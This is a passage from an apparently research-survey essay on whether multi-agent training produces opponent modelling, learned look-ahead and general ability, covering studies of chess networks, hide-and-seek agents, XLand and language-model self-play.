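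Later designs predict different things, such as the opponent's next action, what the opponent can see or the state of the whole game some steps later. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compared three of these designs with a learner that had no opponent model. None was best in every setting, and in one version of the chase game, the design that predicted future states did worse than the learner with no opponent model. The differences between methods generally grew when the opponents were more varied, which fits the kitchen results.

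Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in their May 2027 conference paper *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, looked more closely at when an opponent model helps. In their game, two agents race for food on an 11 × 11 grid, and each sees only a few squares around itself. They call a view of two squares thick fog and a view of five squares thin fog.

They added a module that predicts which food the opponent is heading for. After each training game, they used the place where the opponent had actually gone as the correct answer for the steps leading up to it. The learner received the module's prediction as an extra input, a map of the opponent's likely destinations.

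The table shows how much more food the learner collected with the module than without it, using the more reliable of two training methods. The map had seven scattered pieces of food, so two equally good players would get 3.5 each.

| Opponent | Thick fog | Thin fog |
|---|---|---|
| Forager that heads for the nearest food (used in training) | +0.64 | +0.41 |
| Forager that picks food at random (new to the learner) | +0.31 | +0.52 |
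| Tracker that races to the food nearest the learner | +0.12 | +0.02 |

The module helped against both foragers but made little difference against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp explain that the learner can't see a forager's destination, whereas a tracker's destination depends on the learner, which already knows its own position. The benefit also depended on how the food was distributed. It mostly disappeared on a map with five pieces of food close together, where losing a race mattered less because more food was nearby. When the learner without the module trained successfully on that map, the module added at most 0.23 pieces.

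To test whether the learner used the predictions, the researchers replaced them with zeros after training. Against the familiar forager in thick fog, the learner's average fell from 3.33 pieces to 2.23, about half a piece below the learner that never had the module. With the more reliable training method, zeroing the predictions removed the module's entire advantage in five of the six cases in the table. This is evidence that the learner used the predictions, although its performance may also have dropped because it had never received an empty map in training.

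With the less reliable training method, much of the advantage remained when the predictions were blanked out. The module helped mainly by making training with this method more stable, since only learners without it ever failed to learn the game properly.

These gains may not come entirely from modelling the opponent. The module could draw on up to 50 past observations that the other learner did not have, so some of its benefit may come from memory. A simpler aid, a map of estimated food and opponent positions, removed almost all of the module's average advantage in thin fog, though not in thick fog. The researchers also ran each version only three times.

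The preliminary runs are more relevant to emergence. When the module and the learner started training together from random weights, the module's early predictions were noise. The learner soon ignored them almost entirely and rarely began using them later, even though the module was still training. Petran and Edelkamp therefore trained the module on recorded games before connecting it to the learner.

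Hubinger and colleagues worried that training might not find search if search is useless in its early stages. The same worry applies here. The designers had already provided the module, its training data and its connection to the learner, but reward alone still did not lead the learner to use it.

A working built-in module is weak evidence that opponent models emerge by themselves, because its designers trained it to make predictions about the opponent. In Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues' system, the agent's reward changes how the agent combines and uses the predictions, but not the parts that make them. Such systems can show that an opponent model would be useful, but ordinary training might not produce one.

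Some designers also build in the search. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes a component that predicts how another player would respond to each action the agent is considering. These predictions are the reply probabilities in the fruit example. A system called OMIS uses its predictions of opponents' actions to simulate the rest of the game before it moves. This is a search over replies, but OMIS's programmers wrote it, so it is not learned optimization.

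### Anticipating what a co-player will learn

Some training methods take into account that a co-player is also learning:

ordinary learning: maximise my return, given your current policy

learning-aware training: maximise my return, given your policy after you have learned from my behaviour

In McNally and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator yields 7 points and mutual cooperation yields 6, so an ordinary learner tends to learn to defect. If the co-player responds by learning to defect too, later rounds yield only 2. A learning-aware method takes that later loss into account.

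Weis and colleagues describe two older ways of taking a co-player's learning into account. One calculates the co-player's next update directly, which requires an assumption about how the co-player learns, and that assumption is inconsistent if the co-player is making the same kind of calculation. The other treats many of the co-player's updates as part of one long game, but it needs some agents to learn quickly while others learn slowly. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that accounts for other agents learning by trial and error from noisy experience. The networks also take long histories of play as input, and these contain traces of how the other agents have been learning.

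In these methods, the training algorithm predicts how other agents will learn. The network it produces might simply cooperate with agents that cooperate, without predicting how they will learn. Training with such a method is therefore not evidence that the network itself models other agents' learning, let alone that it searches.

Weis and colleagues trained their networks against a mixture of opponents, so they did not need special assumptions about how co-players learn. The networks learned to adjust to each opponent, which counts as adaptation on the four-part scale but does not show how they represented that opponent.

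Their method with built-in planning did search over a co-player's replies. Its simulations included the other player's moves and gave an estimated return, Q, for each possible action. The method then adjusted the network's original preferences:

new probability of an action ∝ original probability × e^(β × Q)

If the network initially gives cooperating and defecting equal probability, the estimated return from cooperating is one point higher than from defecting, and β is 1, the probability of cooperating rises to about 73%. The researchers then retrained the network on games played this way, so it could learn some of the simulations' results. But they had designed the simulations themselves. Nobody has shown whether the networks trained without built-in planning compare possible futures or follow a learned rule for reciprocating.

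### Looking ahead in chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero contains the closest known case of a network that learned to search over an opponent's replies. The program combines a neural network, which suggests promising moves, with a conventional search, which explores them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network still plays very well on its own, with a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess.

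The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In each puzzle, the player makes a first move, the opponent replies and the player makes a follow-up move. The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the activity for one square from the altered run into the original run.

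Changing the square where the follow-up move would land had an unusually large effect on the first move. In one of the later layers, the average effect was enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, the most influential other square had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%. A probe predicted where the follow-up move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

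The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the follow-up move's square back to the first move's square. Cutting it reduced the correct move's chances by at least as much as a fall from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of puzzles. These results are strong evidence that the network represents its own future moves and uses them to choose its current one.

The evidence about the opponent is weaker, because the squares involved in the opponent's reply did not have a similarly large effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may usually have been obvious. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, so both moves ended on the same square, although this overlap did not fully explain the result. The study also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so it did not test whether the network compares alternatives.

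Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, did test this, using 609 positions with two good first moves that the network rated about equally. Disrupting the follow-up move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as would be expected if it compares where the two moves lead. Cruz also found signs that the network looks as far as the seventh move in a sequence, counting both players' moves, though these were weak at that depth.

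Probes could read the opponent's replies from the network, but, as before, disrupting this information had no significant direct effect. Cruz could not rule out that the network was recognising sophisticated patterns instead of planning. The studies therefore show that information about the network's own future moves affects its choice of move, with some evidence that it searches among them, but they show only that information about the opponent's replies can be read. Searching over those replies would require considering several answers to the same move, which neither study tested.

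The chess network also does not show that competition by itself produces look-ahead, because it learned to match the move preferences of an earlier version of the program, which had searched each position. The training data contained only the results of the search, so the network still had to learn its own way of reproducing them. But this training may favour look-ahead far more than rewarding only wins would, and the Sokoban network was trained without search results.

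Look-ahead inside a network doesn't always determine its move, either. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the chess network would choose at each layer. They found thousands of puzzles where the middle layers chose the right move and the last layers replaced it, usually with a quieter one. Most of the right moves involved giving up a piece. The look-ahead still seemed to work in these positions, but a learned bias toward safe play overrode it. When the researchers weakened that bias, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles in their main set of such failures.

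The chess network also has little to gain from modeling a particular opponent, because it can see the whole board and do well by assuming a strong reply. In Overcooked, the learner has to find out what its partner is like, but it can then choose its actions with a simple rule. A better test would hide the opponent's type and make the opponent's replies matter several moves ahead. Researchers could then change the network's estimate of that type and see whether it predicts different replies and whether it changes its own move to suit them.

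## Does training among other agents produce general ability?

An agent may learn more by training against opponents, even if it never models them. Opponents that keep improving give it new problems to solve, and the skills it gains might be useful outside the game. There is good evidence that opponents can keep an agent learning, but much less evidence that the skills it learns are general.

### Why the problems might not run out

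In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), Leibo, Hughes and colleagues imagine a player alone at a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and after finding it the player has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

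AI researchers face a similar problem, because an agent stops improving once it has mastered its environments, and someone then has to build new ones. Training the agent among other learners can do some of this work. Whenever one learner changes its strategy, the best response for the others changes too, so they try new things because their old strategies have stopped working. This process, called an autocurriculum, can also happen without rivalry. For example, a village that shares a pasture may start punishing people who graze too many animals, which creates a new problem because everyone would rather leave the punishing to others.

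An agent trained on a fixed set of tasks should stop improving once it has mastered them all. If it trains among other learners instead, new skills should keep appearing, each in response to the one before, even though the rules and rewards stay the same. But it doesn't follow that these skills will transfer, since a player could keep improving at Go without getting better at anything else.

### Hide-and-seek

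OpenAI produced such a sequence in a simulated game of hide-and-seek, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019). The researchers trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a space with walls, boxes and ramps, which the agents could move and lock in place. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game. Hiders then gained a point for each time step when all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, while seekers scored the opposite. The agents received no reward for using the objects.

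| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders lock boxes together or against walls to make a shelter |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get in |
| About 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
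| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when hiders learned to lock the ramps. Agents could ride a box only because a quirk in the simulation let them push themselves along while holding it beneath them. The researchers doubted that a seventh strategy would appear, so even this autocurriculum probably stops producing new strategies eventually.

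The full sequence of six stages also depended on varied surroundings. With randomly placed walls, all six appeared even when one hider played one seeker with a fixed set of boxes. Without walls, games between teams of varying size reached only four stages, and one-on-one games reached only two. Rivals were present every time, so rivalry alone did not produce the full sequence. But removing the walls also took away useful building material, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

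To test whether the skills transferred, the researchers trained the agents further on five new tasks. They compared these agents with some that started from scratch and some that had earlier been rewarded for exploring unfamiliar situations.

| New task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
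| Move boxes onto marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slower learning |

The shelter result is the strongest evidence against general ability, because the hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. If competition builds general ability, agents from later stages should also do better than agents from earlier ones. They did when the task was to return to the start, where agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first. But skill at moving objects in the new tasks was unrelated to the stage, and agents from the first stage were the best at counting. Baker and colleagues suspected that the agents had learned useful skills in a tangled form that was hard to reuse.

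### When everything varies at once

Two years later, DeepMind reported much broader transfer. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D environment in which each task had three parts:

task = (world, goals of all players, policies of the other players)

The world might be open ground or a maze on several levels. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The other players might have the same goal, an opposing one or something in between. The trained agents earned at least some reward on every test level that a human could solve. They also performed well at hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which the researchers had excluded from training.

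Because the worlds, goals and co-players all varied, the result doesn't show which of them made the agents general. To test whether the co-players mattered, researchers would need to compare agents trained on the same worlds and goals, some with one unchanging co-player and others with many that learned.

Stooke and colleagues did find that training on a fixed distribution of tasks worked badly, and that adjusting the tasks to the agent's performance was particularly important. This supports the idea that challenges should keep changing. But much of the change came from a program the researchers had written, so a useful curriculum need not come from rivals.

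In 2023, DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent in an expanded version of XLand, and this agent also benefited from more training tasks. More recent tests of transfer use language models, which can take an ordinary mathematics test after learning a game.

### Language models that play against themselves

In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a trading game, and its only reward is the result of each game. The researchers then tested five models on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, they trained other copies of each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

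| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The large gains were all in base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The other two models gained only one or two points. Self-play may therefore mostly bring out reasoning that a base model could already do but rarely wrote down.

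The choice of opponent mattered. Training against an opponent that moved at random failed completely. Against a fixed language model, performance improved at first, then levelled off as the learner found ways to exploit its opponent. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with fixed opponents. A model that learned tic-tac-toe against a fixed expert became better at that game than a self-play model, but worse at Connect Four. One that learned poker this way scored exactly zero at every other game, which suggests that it may have stopped producing valid moves.

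Self-play also needed a correction for the players' roles. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so Liu and colleagues judged each result against what was normal for that role:

advantage = result − average result for that role in that game

Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its benchmark scores fell.

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, got much smaller gains from SPIRAL. They ran its official code on Qwen3-4B-Base, and the average over the same eight benchmarks rose by 4.4 points, compared with 10.5 in the original study. Half of the 4.4-point rise came from a single mathematics benchmark. The score on one competition benchmark did not change, and on another it fell from 50% to 45%, a difference of two questions out of 40. This was not a clean replication, because Feng and colleagues were promoting a rival method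 and used fewer processors, but it does suggest that the size of the gain is unreliable.

Their own method uses GPT-4 to judge the reasoning in each game and gives more weight to reasoning that would also apply elsewhere. It gained about 10 points. If rewarding general reasoning directly makes this much difference, winning games may be a weak incentive to develop it.

### Is the opponent necessary?

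The SPIRAL experiments lack an important comparison with training on ordinary problems that have no opponent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for training by imitation in *GameSmith*. They had language models write new two-player games, for a total of 29 families of games including SPIRAL's three. Smaller models first imitated a larger one playing these games against itself, then played against themselves. Other copies of the smaller models imitated the same larger model either playing only SPIRAL's games or solving logic and mathematics problems. All the copies imitated the same amount of text. The table shows average scores on 13 benchmarks.

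| Model | Before | Ordinary problems | SPIRAL's three games | 29 families of games | 29 families, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Training on ordinary problems worked about as well as training on SPIRAL's games for three of the models and far better for Mistral, so this kind of improvement does not require an opponent. Li and colleagues found that self-play after imitation added 0.3 to 2.8 points, but they did not compare it with reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, so that gain may not depend on having an opponent either.

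The written reasoning seems to matter more than the moves. When Li and colleagues removed the reasoning and had Qwen3-4B-Base imitate only the moves, the model's average fell to 28.8, well below its starting average.

Training on more varied games also helped. With the number of example games held constant, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23. But with all 29 families, adding examples beyond about 1,000 made little difference. SPIRAL provides weaker evidence for variety. Poker alone raised the same model to 43.4 on that study's benchmarks, and adding the other two games raised it only to 44.5.

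Training with others might instead improve mainly social skills, as living in larger groups seemed to do for lemurs. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on competitive games and on Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The model's average score on seven benchmarks rose by 2.1 points when it worked alone, and by 3.0 and 3.5 points in systems where several agents collaborate or debate. The larger gains in multi-agent systems fit this idea, but the difference is too small to be convincing.

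Some of what the models learn resembles learned optimization. In one SPIRAL poker game, the model calculated that folding would lose one chip and calling would lose two, then folded. Late in training, this kind of case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. But base models have already been trained on a great deal of such reasoning by humans, so self-play may have made it more common rather than created it.

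Another way to encourage it is to train a model on the results of a search through possible moves. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that this raised Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate in unfamiliar games from 15% to 45%, and its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6. People programmed that search, so, as with the chess network, competition alone did not produce it.

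### Where self-play fails

In the energy model of brain evolution, an arms race could collapse because brains needed too much energy. An arms race in self-play can also stall if the players cycle through the same strategies. If one player always chooses rock, its rival learns to choose paper. The first player then switches to scissors, and the rival switches to rock. Each new strategy beats the last, but neither player has improved. Leibo and colleagues warn that this can also happen in more complicated games if agents forget how to beat old strategies.

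Throughout training, SPIRAL's model won between 51% and 52% of its games against a slightly earlier version of itself. It could have done so by improving steadily or by cycling through the same strategies, and the win rate doesn't show which. An autocurriculum can also end. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, so every result equals the average, the advantage is zero and learning stops.

The usual remedy for cycling is to train against many past versions of the agent as well as the latest. Against an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors players, every move does equally well, so training no longer pushes the agent to keep switching. But past versions no longer learn, so, like the cooking partners with fixed policies, they are a form of task diversity, which self-play generates without anyone designing it.

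Researchers could test whether rivals contribute anything beyond variety by saving all the opponents from one self-play run and training a new agent against them in random order. If the new agent became as capable as the original, variety would be enough to explain the original's ability. If it did worse, that would suggest that opponents need to improve alongside the learner or respond to what it does.

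Cooperating agents can develop habits that work only with familiar partners, as in the grid game where each pair settled on its own way to pass. In Hanabi, players can't see their own cards and rely on one another's hints, so partners can easily develop a private code. Yuan and colleagues scored their model only when it played with copies of itself, so a private code would have counted as success. Jha and colleagues compared two possible remedies, varied partners and varied environments, which are both forms of task diversity.

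Self-play doesn't always generate enough variety. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program that had reached superhuman strength through self-play. The attacker won most of its games against KataGo by luring it into unusual positions that it misjudged, even though amateurs could beat the attacker. Such positions seldom arise in self-play, even over a huge number of games, because both sides play the same way. Training KataGo against the attacker helped with the known trick, but newly trained attackers found other ways to win. The remedy was again a wider range of opponents, but researchers had to train them separately because self-play had not produced them.
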